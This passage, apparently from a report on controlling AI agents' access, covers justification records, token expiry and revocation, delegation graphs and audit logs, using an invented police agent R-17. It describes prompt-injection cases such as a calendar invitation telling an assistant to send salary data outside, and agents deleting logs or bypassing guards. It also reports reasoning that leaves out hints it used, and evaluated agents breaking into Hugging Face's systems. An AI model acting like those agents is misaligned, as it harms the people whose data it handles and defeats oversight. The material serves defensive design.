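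The entries were still weak evidence of why any single search was run. "ICE" could mean a deportation or a joint investigation of drug smuggling, and 404 Media had to collect statements from police departments and sheriffs' offices to find out what the entries meant. The count of 4,000 is also not a reliable total for immigration searches on the network. It would miss the same search if the officer had typed "investigation", and it includes some lookups with only a possible link to immigration.

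### Working out the reason from other records

Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. Staff need quick access to patients' records, so hospitals often grant more access than people need and rely on the log to catch misuse afterwards. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) thought it too great a burden to make doctors type a reason each time they open a record. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, they instead had software look for the reason in data the hospital already kept.

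In their method, an explanation is a chain of database entries that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects the two and explains why Dr Dave opened her record. An appointment with another doctor would explain it only if another table showed that the two doctors worked together. A template is a database query that finds every access with the same kind of chain. The method classifies each access as explained or unexplained, because the researchers thought that patients and auditors would struggle to interpret a probability.

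A test of the idea used one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with names removed. The logs contained about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. A handful of basic templates explained 90% of the accesses. These covered appointments, visits and documents involving the employee who opened the record, as well as repeat accesses to a record by the same employee.

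Many of the accesses were explained as repeat accesses, which is a poor explanation because the rule would also justify an employee's second look at a neighbour's record after snooping once. Among first accesses, the templates for appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%, although 75% concerned patients who had such an event on file. The appointments table named the doctor but not the nurses who worked with that doctor.

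To fill the gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the first six days of the log to group employees who tended to open the same patients' records. One group contained the staff of the cancer centre. With the groups added, the templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

Looser templates also wrongly explain more accesses. The researchers measured this by adding fake accesses that each paired a random employee with a random patient. With the grouping they preferred, more than 90% of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology data, that share fell from about 93% to 66%.

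Random pairs are also easier to catch than real snooping. If a nurse looked up a former partner who was a patient on her ward, the database would contain a good explanation for the access. The method shows that an employee could have had a work reason, but not that the employee did.

If 6% of a week's 4.5 million accesses have no explanation, the hospital has about 270,000 to investigate, and many will be innocent. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a later method that compares each user with similar users, but notes that the method relied on past data from one site and ignored the time of day.

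Police could use the same approach for plate searches. One template might require that the plate appears in a case file and that the searcher is working on the case. A search for the former partner's car would not match this template. The template would also need to require that the plate was in the file before the search, or a detective could search first and add the plate later. Fabbri and LeFevre use a similar condition for repeat accesses, which count only if the other access came first.

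This would at least partly meet the British objection about officers' time, and it might satisfy Article 25, which requires only that the log make it possible to establish the justification. If nobody has written down the lead yet, a person still has to record the reason.

### Who should write an agent's reason

When an AI agent requests access, the detective, the agent or the policy system could write the reason. The detective can explain why the search matters and answer for it. The agent, R-17, can state which search it is about to run. The policy system, the software that compares each request with the grant, can record which conditions the request met.

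R-17 could write the reason for every search without taking any officer's time, but a reviewer would learn little from how convincing those reasons were. A language model writes a justification the same way it writes the search request, by generating text that fits the material it is given. R-17 could produce 40 neat paragraphs for 40 searches, each with the right case number and a sentence about the witness, and an equally convincing paragraph for a search that has nothing to do with the burglary.

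The same mistake can also affect both the search and the reason logged for it. In one of Auth0's scenarios, a user asks an agent to schedule a meeting, and an attacker adds an instruction to the request to send the company's customer contacts to an outside address. The agent cannot tell the two instructions apart and carries out both. If it had to log a reason, it could report, without making anything up, that the user had asked for the export. Similarly, a false note planted in R-17's case file would influence the search and then appear in the log as the reason for it.

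A false reason from an officer, such as an invented link to a burglary, points to intent. The same entry from an agent such as R-17 is also weaker evidence. It is still a useful sign that something went wrong, but the cause may be a bad instruction, a misread file or a fault in the model, and the investigator has to find out which.

It is probably best to divide the work. The detective writes the purpose and the fact behind it once for the whole grant, and the policy system records the result of every check. R-17 adds a short note to each search, citing a document in the case file so that a reviewer can open the source instead of judging the wording. The log labels this note as the agent's own statement.

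In Auth0's design, before the task starts, the application prompts the model to list the tools it will need and turns that list into permissions. Auth0 concedes that the model can get this wrong and that an injected instruction can widen the stated purpose, but says the later check on each tool call provides the real protection, however the permissions were chosen. That seems too optimistic, because if an injected instruction reaches the model before it makes the list, the list may include an export tool, and the check will then allow calls to that tool. A person, or a rule that a person wrote, needs to approve the scope before the permissions are granted.

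### Before the search or after it

Recording the reason before a search leaves time to stop it. It also means that the person writing the reason can't yet know what the search will find. A detective who has already seen that a car was parked outside a suspect's house can easily write a reason that makes the search look well judged.

The problem is worse with agents. If someone asks R-17 a month later why it ran a search, it will write a plausible explanation from whatever records survive, but that explanation may give a reason the agent never had.

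Some searches are too urgent to wait for a written reason. If a child is missing, the department may let R-17 search at once and have the detective supply the reason within the hour, as long as the log shows when the search ran and when the reason was added, and marks the entry as late. Auth0 acknowledges that purposes also change during a task. A narrow scope then interrupts legitimate work, while a broad one allows the excessive access that scoping was meant to prevent. For an agent running in the background, Auth0 suggests sending an approval request to the user's phone. However the change is approved, the log should keep the original reason and add the new one beside it.

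### R-17's justification record

The record below combines all four forms. Like the rest of the burglary example, its contents are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Record and version | J-118, version 1 | Policy system |
| Requester | The detective's name and badge number | Sign-in system |
| Agent | R-17 | Policy system |
| Tool and operation | Plate-reader database, read-only | Detective |
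| Purpose | Burglary, from a fixed list | Detective |
| Case number | 26-0412, open, with the detective on the case | Detective; the policy system checks the case register |
| Factual basis | "Witness saw a grey car leave the scene. Plate began 7KD4." | Detective |
| Source of the fact | Witness statement 3 in the case file | Detective; the policy system checks that the document exists |
| Permitted searches | Plates beginning 7KD4, sightings since the night of the burglary, 40 searches at most | Detective proposes; sergeant decides |
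| Period | 09:00 to 13:00 | Sergeant |
| Time written | 08:41 | Policy system |
| Approval | The sergeant's name, 08:52 | Sergeant |
| Amendments | None | Policy system |

After 08:52 nobody can edit version 1. Each search then gets a shorter entry that refers back to version 1. At 10:15, R-17 looks up a full plate that begins with 7KD4 and cites witness statement 3. The policy system records that the search is within the permitted limits and is the sixth of 40.

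At 10:20, R-17 requests the former partner's plate, which begins with different characters. The database denies the request, and the log records the plate, the denial and whatever reason R-17 gave. The sergeant can then ask the detective where the request came from.

At 11:10, R-17 finds that the grey car had plates stolen from another vehicle. The detective writes version 2, which adds the car's true plate and cites the theft report. R-17 can't search for that plate until the sergeant approves version 2 at 11:16.

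The policy system can confirm that witness statement 3 exists, but not that it mentions a grey car. If the detective made up the car, every field would still match and the system would still allow every search until someone read the statement.

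## Making permissions expire

If the detective made up the grey car, R-17's access to the plate database would still end at 13:00, even if nobody had read the witness statement. Expiry limits the harm from a false recorded reason because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. But the recorded time only takes effect if software refuses searches at the database after 13:00, and several ordinary settings can keep access open anyway.

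### From the grant to the refusal

The usual method is OAuth, which divides the work between the program that wants access, the server that issues tokens and the tool that holds the data. For R-17, these are the host, the department's token issuer and the plate database. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft successor to OAuth 2.0, set out a cycle that would run like this for R-17:

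1. At 09:00, the host presents the grant to the issuer and receives an access token and a refresh token. The access token opens the database for ten minutes. The refresh token only serves to get more access tokens.
2. The host attaches the access token to each search. The database must check that the token hasn't expired and that it covers the requested data.
3. At 09:10, the access token expires, and the database refuses the next search.
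4. The host sends the refresh token to the issuer, never to the database. The issuer must confirm that the grant is still active before it issues a new access token.
5. The cycle repeats until 13:00, when the grant ends and the issuer refuses.

R-17 uses up to 24 access tokens over four hours because the issuer applies the department's policy only when it creates a token. After that, the database just validates the token. It doesn't have to consult a policy server at every search, but it acts on a decision up to ten minutes old. If the sergeant withdraws the grant, the withdrawal takes effect at the next renewal.

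The refresh token also needs an end date. OAuth 2.0 has no rule about this, according to Watson's draft *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (2026). The draft would forbid access and refresh tokens from outlasting the authorization behind them. If R-17 renewed at 12:55, its new access token would have to last five minutes instead of ten. An issuer could let the refresh token last longer and check the grant's end date at each renewal, but Watson warns that keeping two dates can lead to bugs that leave access open.

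Agents can reach tools through the Model Context Protocol, which uses a subset of OAuth for authorization. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets each tool's developer decide whether to support it. If a web-based tool does, the agent's software must send an access token with every request, and the tool must reject tokens issued for a different tool and answer expired ones with the error code 401. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but gives no number. A contributor to the protocol, writing for the agent software company Arcade.dev, mentions 15 minutes or perhaps an hour.

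These rules do not apply to tools that run as local programs on the agent's computer. Such tools take their credentials from their environment. These credentials can be long-lived keys, and the protocol does not make them expire.

The July 2026 revision of the protocol also removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each request is now independent, which makes it harder for a tool to check R-17 once at 09:00 and rely on that result for the rest of the day.

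### What should end the permission

A time limit is the easiest kind to enforce because the database can compare the token's end time with its own clock, without waiting for a message. But someone has to guess how long the work will take, and R-17 might finish early or need until 13:30.

Limiting permissions by task fits the work better. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes that each credential expire no later than the task it serves. Tomorrow's run of the same job counts as a new task. But it is hard to decide when a task is over. If R-17 made that decision, it could keep the task open by checking for new sightings of the car. Silverlock therefore also gives each task a maximum lifetime, which renewing the credential can't extend.

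OAuth lets a program end its access early when the work is done. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that the program can send to tell the issuer it no longer needs a token. When the detective marks the car as found, the host could send this request to end the agent's access before the token expires.

The grant's limit of 40 searches caps the amount of data rather than the time. A signed token can't record how many times it has been used, so the database or the issuer has to keep a tally. Zhou and Zhang's November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), shows how separate tallies fail. An agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two others, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. The system can prevent this by checking the remaining quantity and reserving part of it in a single indivisible step.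 Without that step, two helpers that each have R-17's limit could run 80 searches.

Inactivity is the fourth possible trigger. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android phones have reset the sensitive permissions of apps that their owners haven't used for a few months, so an app has to ask again for access to the camera or location. Hardt and colleagues similarly recommend that refresh tokens expire if a program hasn't used them for some time. This removes access from agents that have stopped running, but an agent that queries a database every hour would keep its access even if nobody had read its results for months. For agents, the inactivity period should probably be measured from the last time a person used the output.

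Watson's worked example combines an inactivity limit with a fixed end date. A user grants access for ten days, and the issuer requires the program to use its refresh token at least every seven. If the program renews on day 2, it gets another seven days, since the grant still has eight left. If it renews on day 7, it gets only three, because the grant ends on day 10. If it first tries to renew on day 8, the issuer refuses, even though the grant has two days left.

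Silverlock adds a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which removes some of an agent's permissions for the rest of the task when the agent reads protected data. Reading its first plate record, for instance, could end R-17's permission to send anything outside the department. The host withholds the record until every enforcement point has confirmed the restriction, so if one doesn't answer, the agent never receives the record. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad rule of this kind will also block harmless work.

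### How long access survives revocation

Expiry and revocation fail in different ways. The expiry time is in the token or the issuer's records from the start, so everyone knows it in advance. A revocation comes later and takes effect only in the systems it has reached. If the sergeant withdraws R-17's grant at 11:00, how long R-17 can keep reading plate records depends on how the database checks tokens.

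Some tokens are self-contained, so the database can validate them alone. The worst case is then that the issuer renewed R-17's token a moment before 11:00. That token is good until 11:10. Computers' clocks rarely agree exactly, so tools often accept a token slightly past its time. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, allows a leeway of up to a few minutes for its own identity tokens, in a passage quoted in the issue report *the iat claim and clock skew issues*. With a leeway of one minute, the database accepts R-17's token until 11:11. If a search starts just before then and takes three minutes, the last result reaches R-17 at 11:14. In general:

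*access after revocation ≤ token lifetime + clock tolerance + longest call already running*

For R-17, that is 10 + 1 + 3 = 14 minutes.

The database can instead ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, using a method that Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines. To reduce traffic, it may store the answer for a while, and a revoked token keeps working during that time. The limit becomes:

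*access after revocation ≤ cache time + longest call already running*

If the database stores answers for 30 seconds, the total is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 minutes. The table compares these two designs with some alternatives, assuming a three-minute search for each.

| How R-17's access ends | Calculation in minutes | Longest remaining access |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation; the database asks the issuer every time | 0 + 3 | 3 minutes |
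| Revocation; the database stores the issuer's answer for 30 seconds | 0.5 + 3 | 3.5 minutes |
| Scheduled expiry at 13:00; the database checks the token alone | 1 + 3 | 4 minutes |
| Revocation of a ten-minute token that the database checks alone | 10 + 1 + 3 | 14 minutes |
| Revocation of a one-hour token that the database checks alone | 60 + 1 + 3 | 64 minutes |
| Revocation of a four-hour token that the database checks alone | 240 + 1 + 3 | 244 minutes |

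Checking with the issuer every time adds little load here, since 40 searches require at most 40 checks. The choice is harder for a service that handles thousands of calls a second, and if the issuer goes down, the service must either refuse everyone or trust old answers. Richer suggests that operators of highly sensitive environments may want to avoid caching entirely, which seems to apply to records of where people have driven.

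Both formulas assume that the issuer stops renewing tokens immediately. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn of a propagation delay, during which only some servers have received a revocation. If one of the department's issuing servers receives it two minutes late, R-17 could get a new token at 11:02, and the 14 minutes would become 16. The revocation request can also fail. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the sender must assume that the token still works and try again.

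The length of the longest call can matter more than any other factor. The Model Context Protocol has an extension for long-running tasks, in which the tool returns a handle that the agent uses later to fetch the result. If R-17 started a two-hour comparison of vehicle photographs just before its token expired, the limits would be 131 minutes and 120.5 minutes, and shortening the token's lifetime would hardly help. The tool would have to cancel running jobs when it was notified of the revocation. Neither formula covers the plate records that R-17 has already copied, which would have to be deleted.

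### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy business records from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales websites. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept contact details, sales records and support cases.

The intruders had entered Salesloft's GitHub account months earlier, then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens there. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they exported data in bulk and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the exports began. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Cloudflare was one of the victims.

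If the thieves had held only ten-minute access tokens, each would have stopped working within ten minutes. A stolen refresh token is a bigger problem because the thief can renew access just as the real program does. An inactivity limit wouldn't have helped, since Drift was in constant use. A task limit is hard to apply to a chatbot that never finishes its task.

Rotation is one of OAuth's two defences against stolen refresh tokens. The issuer replaces the refresh token at every renewal. If a thief and the real program both use the same token, the second attempt reveals the theft because the token is no longer valid. The issuer can't tell which of them is the thief, so it ends the grant, and the real program has to get a new grant. The Model Context Protocol requires rotation for programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a user's own computer.

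The other defence ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that the token can't be used without it. In Silverlock's design, the host holds this key and the model never receives it. That might not have stopped the Drift intruders, who were inside the company's cloud systems and might also have taken the keys. The breach is strong evidence against tokens that work until somebody revokes them, but weaker evidence that short-lived access tokens alone would have prevented it.

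### Silent renewal and "always allow"

Programs use refresh tokens to renew access without notifying anyone, so that nobody has to sign in every 15 minutes. For example, Hardt and colleagues allow an issuer to keep extending a refresh token as long as the program uses it at least once every seven days. If R-17's token worked that way and the grant had no end date, one search a week would maintain the access indefinitely.

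Watson states that a refresh token cannot renew an authorization, only supply new access tokens within it. This limits how long an agent keeps its access, provided the authorization ends at a sensible time. But Watson's draft also lets an issuer report a very large number, such as ten years in seconds, in place of "no limit". An auditor who checks only that every grant has an end date would approve such a grant.

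The department could refuse to issue refresh tokens. The Model Context Protocol leaves this decision to the issuer, and one reason for caution, given in its proposal on refresh tokens, is that a malicious program could claim to support them to get long-lived access. But refusing them would make revocation less effective if the department instead issued one access token that lasted all morning. If the database checks tokens without consulting the issuer, a revocation at 09:01 would leave R-17 with access for almost four hours.

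Many agent programs ask the user before a tool call and offer an "always allow" button, which turns consent to one action into a standing permission. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that store such choices as reusable rules, and suggest reusing an approval only while its original conditions still hold. The button should therefore add a log entry and create an ordinary grant with a tool, a purpose and an end date, so that approval for burglary 26-0412 doesn't cover next month's case.

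### When agents pass permissions on

Suppose R-17 gives part of the work to R-18, an agent that compares photographs of cars. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan. It can also continue after the parent's permission ends. If the sergeant revokes the grant at 11:00, R-17's token may work until 11:10. Just before it expires, R-17 could use it to get R-18 a ten-minute token, which would last until 11:20. The clock tolerance and a running search could extend R-18's access to 11:24, which is 24 minutes after the revocation instead of 14. Each further agent in the chain could add another ten minutes.

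The issuer can fix this by ending every child's token no later than its parent's, which brings the limit back to 14 minutes. If the issuer also checks the original grant before creating R-18's token, it can refuse to create one after 11:00.

A simple chain makes it obvious who should lose access. It is less obvious when several agents share a helper. R-21, an agent working on a car theft, might also delegate to R-18, which in turn delegates to R-19. If the sergeant withdraws only the link from R-17 to R-18, the other two links into and out of R-18 are still valid. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat the agents as points in a graph and the delegations as arrows between them. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point. When someone removes an arrow *e* from the graph *G*, the agents that should lose access are:

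*T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)*

Here *reach* means all the agents that such a path leads to. Since R-18 still has a path through R-21, *T* is empty and R-18 and R-19 keep working. A system that cuts off everything below the withdrawn link would stop both and interrupt the car theft case. If R-21 weren't involved and R-19 belonged to a neighbouring department, a system that searches only its own records would make the opposite error, stopping R-18 but missing R-19.

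When several grants expire at the same moment, the system must remove all of them before it works out who still has access. Suppose R-17's and R-21's delegations to R-18 both end at 13:00. If the system calculates the effect of each expiry separately, it will treat the other delegation as still valid each time, and R-18 and R-19 will keep their access without a valid grant.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 contained an agent with more than one parent. Their method kept access for shared agents in all 320 cases where cutting off everything below the withdrawn link would have removed it. In 200 random graphs, that cruder method cut off too many agents for 63.5% to 100% of withdrawn links, depending on how the researchers chose them. Because they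 replayed withdrawals on recorded and generated graphs, the results don't show how often the problem arises in real organizations.

VERA also doesn't cover how fast a revocation spreads, so the delays calculated above still apply. Its rule that any surviving path is enough to keep a permission suits a police database only if the graph records the case as well as the tool. R-18 may go on searching plates for the car theft, but it should lose permission to search them for the burglary. If the graph recorded only "may search plates", R-18 could continue searching for both cases.

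### Unfinished work and scheduled jobs

If R-17's access expires during a search, the agent loses the result but can repeat the search under a new grant. Expiry during a payment is harder to recover from. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. If the connection then times out, the agent gets no confirmation of whether the payment went through, and retrying could make the payment twice.

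A service can recognize a repeated request if both attempts carry the same identifier. This is harder under the Model Context Protocol, because when a response breaks off, the agent's software must resend the request under a new request number. The identifier that links the two attempts must go elsewhere, for instance in one of the tool's inputs. Even that may fail, because an agent can respond to a timeout by splitting the payment or switching to another tool. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record the outcome as unknown, and count the money as possibly spent, until the service confirms what happened.

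Telling an agent's software when its access will end would help. Hardt and colleagues see no need to tell a program when its refresh token expires, since the program can't do anything different with the information. Watson disagrees, because a program that has the date can warn its user in time, and the draft would require issuers to send it. Watson's argument is stronger for agents. If a host has the expiry time, then at 12:56, with four minutes left, it can hold off on a long search and save a note of where R-17 stopped.

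Scheduled jobs raise a different problem because nobody is awake to approve a permission at 02:00. Some fail because the software never requested a refresh token. Arcade.dev's contributor says everything works on the first day, then the connection breaks the next morning. Developers may be tempted to fix this with a refresh token that never expires.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a company's payment report with its ledgers every night. A person approves a template once, which lists the report, two ledgers and the finance channel where the agent may post a summary. Each night the scheduler starts a new task under that template, with a credential that lasts at most ten minutes. A credential stolen the next morning would already have expired. But the template is still a standing permission. A template for a nightly search of plates could keep producing valid credentials long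 after the case had closed, unless the template also has an end date and somebody has to reapprove it.

### Microsoft Entra's sponsors

Cloudflare's model is a design for others to build. Microsoft Entra, an identity service that many organizations use for staff accounts, implements some of the same ideas. Microsoft began extending it to AI agents in 2025. An organization can give each agent its own identity and name a human sponsor, who is responsible for the agent's purpose and access but doesn't have to run it technically.

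Agents can receive access through packages, which bundle group memberships, permissions for applications and administrative roles. The policy for a package determines who may request it, who approves the request and when the access ends. The administrator can set access to end on a date, after a number of days or hours, or never. As the end approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the access expires. If the sponsor leaves the organization, the sponsor's manager becomes the sponsor.

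Automatic expiry is important because it removes an agent's access even when everyone is too busy to review it, whereas a standing permission would remain in place. It is less effective when the administrator sets no end date, or when a manager inherits an agent they know nothing about and extends its access to be safe.

The package's end date also doesn't replace the token's. An Entra access token lasts between 60 and 90 minutes by default. If a tool checks only the token, and R-17's other figures stay the same, access could continue for 90 + 1 + 3 = 94 minutes after someone removed the package. That would be a small overrun for an agent that works for months, but more than a third of the length of R-17's original grant.

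### Interruptions and approvals nobody reads

Short time limits on permissions interrupt work. Watson expects the worst effects in programs that run in the background, such as one that manages travel plans from a user's calendar, because the user may not notice right away that the program has stopped. Frequent permission prompts can also weaken security. Silverlock argues that people who see many mostly harmless prompts soon approve them all, and cites Windows User Account Control, which showed confirmation prompts so often that users stopped paying attention to them.

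The argument is plausible, but Silverlock offers no measurements to support it. The Windows prompts also interrupted people while they were working, which a request to extend an agent's access doesn't have to do. Zhou and Zhang want future tests of agent permissions to record how often users have to step in, as well as whether the protection works. Those figures would show whether the benefit of ending access sooner outweighs the harm from careless approvals.

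Distinguishing tokens from grants answers much of the objection. R-17's 24 tokens need only one decision from the sergeant, because software handles every renewal within the four hours. Cutting the token lifetime to five minutes would double the number of tokens without adding any prompts. Cutting the grant to 30 minutes would require eight decisions in a morning, or 80 for a sergeant responsible for ten such agents. A department can therefore make token lifetimes as short as its systems can handle, but it should keep grants long enough for a person to consider each one.

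Silverlock suggests comparing a template with the logs of its earlier runs, then proposing to remove unused permissions or add ones that legitimate work failed without. A policy owner decides, and the change applies only to future tasks. The department could use logs of past searches to adjust time limits in the same way. Four hours is too long if most burglary searches finish within 90 minutes, and too short if detectives keep asking for extensions at 13:00. Silverlock warns against reading too much into such patterns, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

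The request to extend should also give the sergeant enough information to judge it. At 12:45, the host could send the number of searches R-17 has used, the plates it has looked up and the detective's reason for needing more time, with a new end time for the sergeant to accept or change. If the sergeant doesn't answer by 13:00, the access ends and the detective has to ask again.

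## Keeping a log that can be trusted

After R-17's access ends at 13:00, the log is the main evidence of how the agent used it. Some people who need that evidence, such as a state auditor or a defence lawyer, will be outsiders with no reason to trust the department's account. They need entries detailed enough to reconstruct each tool call, and a way to tell whether anyone has changed the entries.

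### What an entry needs

Short log entries can be enough for a conventional program, because one person signs in and the username identifies them. A request to an AI agent may pass through several other agents before it reaches a tool, and the link to the person who made it can be lost even when each agent presents a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider a tool call with this gap more dangerous than one with no credentials, because it passes every check and looks legitimate. In a 2026 survey they cite, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

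An entry should name the agent, the responsible person and the delegation chain between them at the time of the call. The last token in the chain may not show who passed the authority on. One protocol in the review, Human Delegation Provenance, has each agent add a signed record of its step, so an auditor can check the whole chain offline.

The entry also needs the grant, the justification, the tool and its inputs, the decision, the result, the time and the policy version, which is easy to forget. If the department tightens its search rules in June, an auditor in July can't tell whether a search in May was allowed unless the entry shows which rules were in force on the day of the search.

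The policy version is central to AgentBound, the design proposed in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026). A checkpoint outside the agent evaluates each action and issues a signed "governance receipt". In the paper's sample receipt, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its token permits this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so the final decision is "review" and a person has to approve the launch. The receipt also identifies the exact text of the rules, so an auditor can retrieve them and rerun the decision. The result can be reproduced because the rules always give the same answer for the same inputs, which a language model might not.

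The sample receipt records the decision but has no field for what happened next. A log needs both, and it is safest to write one record before the call and another after it. If the system writes to the log only after the call and crashes during a search, the log will not show a search that may have returned data.

Investigators may also need to know what the agent read. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A log of only tool calls could show what each agent did but not which messages influenced it.

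Recording every influence takes a lot of resources, since a single job can involve dozens of calls and thousands of documents. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping the full history for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest. A search of where people have driven is probably high-risk.

### Two entries from R-17's log

The table shows two invented entries. The first is the search at 10:15, under version 1 of the justification. The second is a request at 13:05 for the car's true plate, which the sergeant had added in version 2.

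| Field | Search at 10:15 | Refused request at 13:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | R-17 | R-17 |
| Responsible people | The detective, who requested the grant; the sergeant, who approved it | The same detective and sergeant |
| Delegation chain | Sergeant → detective → R-17 → plate database | Sergeant → detective → R-17 → plate database |
| Grant and token | Grant G-118; eighth token, valid from 10:10 to 10:20 | Grant G-118, ended at 13:00; 24th token, expired at 13:00 |
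| Justification | J-118, version 1; R-17's note cites witness statement 3 | J-118, version 2; R-17's note cites the theft report |
| Tool and arguments | Plate database, read-only; plate 7KD4193, sightings since the burglary | Plate database, read-only; plate 5MRB820, sightings since the burglary |
| Policy version | Plate-search rules, version 12 | Plate-search rules, version 12 |
| Decision | Allowed; search 6 of 40 | Refused; outside the permitted hours |
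| Result | Three sightings, with their record numbers | No data; error code 401 |
| Time | Received 10:15:02, answered 10:15:05 | Received and refused 13:05:11 |

An auditor can see from the second entry that R-17 had been allowed to search for the plate, and that the request failed only because it came after the permission expired. The job probably overran. If the database had logged only the error code, the auditor couldn't have distinguished this request from an attempt to look up somebody unconnected to the burglary.

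### Seven requirements for authorization

In a September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for controlling what agents do. They derived the requirements from failures described in the literature and do not claim the list is complete. The right-hand column applies each requirement to R-17.

| Requirement | What it means | What R-17's log should show |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every call leads back through a verified chain to a person | The detective and sergeant as well as R-17 |
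| Explicit delegation | The grant states the permitted operations, data, time and purpose | Grant G-118 and justification J-118 |
| Monotonic attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received | The limits on any helper, next to R-17's own |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent can infer from all its calls together | Every search, in a form that a reviewer can analyse as a set |
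| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, even if a token is still valid | When the grant ended, and any later attempts |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent control can stop each call | Which control decided, and under which rule |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Records are attributable to people and hard to alter unnoticed | Evidence that nobody has changed or removed entries |

The paper then rated ten families of existing mechanisms against the list. None fully met the requirement on aggregation. Each of R-17's 40 searches could be within its limits, yet together they might reveal where a driver sleeps, works and worships. A control that examines one call at a time can't detect this, so for now someone has to look for it in the log afterwards.

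Attribution, time limits and audit scored better, but mainly within a single organization. Even there, commercial systems leave gaps. For example, according to the review, Amazon's Bedrock Agents ties every call to the agent's verified service role but not to a human sponsor. Two of the review's authors based the ratings on published work, so they may have missed systems that companies use but haven't documented.

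### A denied call, from instruction to log

The review illustrates the requirements with a hypothetical example. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and the system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside email address. When the invitation arrives, the system labels its text as untrusted.

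The assistant follows the planted sentence and tries to look up the salary. The enforcement point, the software that allows or blocks each call, blocks the request because the personnel system is outside the task and the instruction came from untrusted text. The assistant then tries to email the outside address, and the enforcement point blocks that too, because the user never gave the assistant permission to send anything.

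The enforcement point logs the people and agents involved, the operation, the inputs with sensitive parts removed, the rule that applied, the untrusted sources and the outcome. The user then sees a readable version of the log entry and can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the permission. The software did not need to recognize the sentence as an attack in either refusal.

What the log can record depends on where the enforcement point sits. A check next to the model receives the proposed email but not what prompted it, unless other software supplies that history. A wrapper around the email tool has the recipient's address but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it has to block all outside email or let this message through. Only a guard with access to the assistant's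 full history can record the real reason for the refusal. But the assistant might bypass that guard, and then only a check at the service would catch the call.

### Who should write the log

The plate database should write the main record of R-17's searches because every search goes through it. The host should write a second record of what R-17 had read before each request. A reviewer can match the two records if they carry the same request number. A search logged by the database but not by the host would suggest that something had bypassed the host.

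R-17 should not have permission to edit either log. An agent that keeps its own log can leave out a call or describe it wrongly, by mistake or because of an instruction planted in a document. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, an agent with broad permissions deletes firewall logs because someone asked it to. Infosecurity Magazine's article recommends that a policy layer make and record each decision, instead of leaving this to the model's reasoning.

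Kaul and colleagues treat the software that runs the agent as untrusted, but still have the agent sign each receipt before the checkpoint adds its own signature. The checkpoint's signature covers the agent's, so a later change to either part is detectable. This protection fails if someone steals the signing keys or if the agent can reach a tool without going through the checkpoint. The researchers have designed a benchmark for the system but have not yet published results.

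Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person intended a particular effect, which a signature alone doesn't provide. The detective's signature can show that the detective asked R-17 to find the burglar's car, but not that the detective wanted the seventeenth search, since the model chose that search.

The department could also save the reasoning that the model writes before each call. This may give an investigator useful leads, but it is weaker evidence than the record of the call. An investigator can check the database to confirm that R-17 searched for 7KD4193, but nobody can directly confirm that the written reasoning includes everything that led to the search. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written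 reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator still couldn't tell from one passage what the model had left out.

In their checklist for new deployments, Surapani and colleagues ask whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions. They think most current deployments would have trouble giving a satisfactory answer.

The department must also decide what happens if the log stops working. The FBI's rules require an alert within an hour, but by then R-17 could have used all 40 searches. In a burglary investigation, the database should refuse searches until logging resumes. In an emergency, the department might accept a temporary local log and copy it to the main one later.

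### Hash chains

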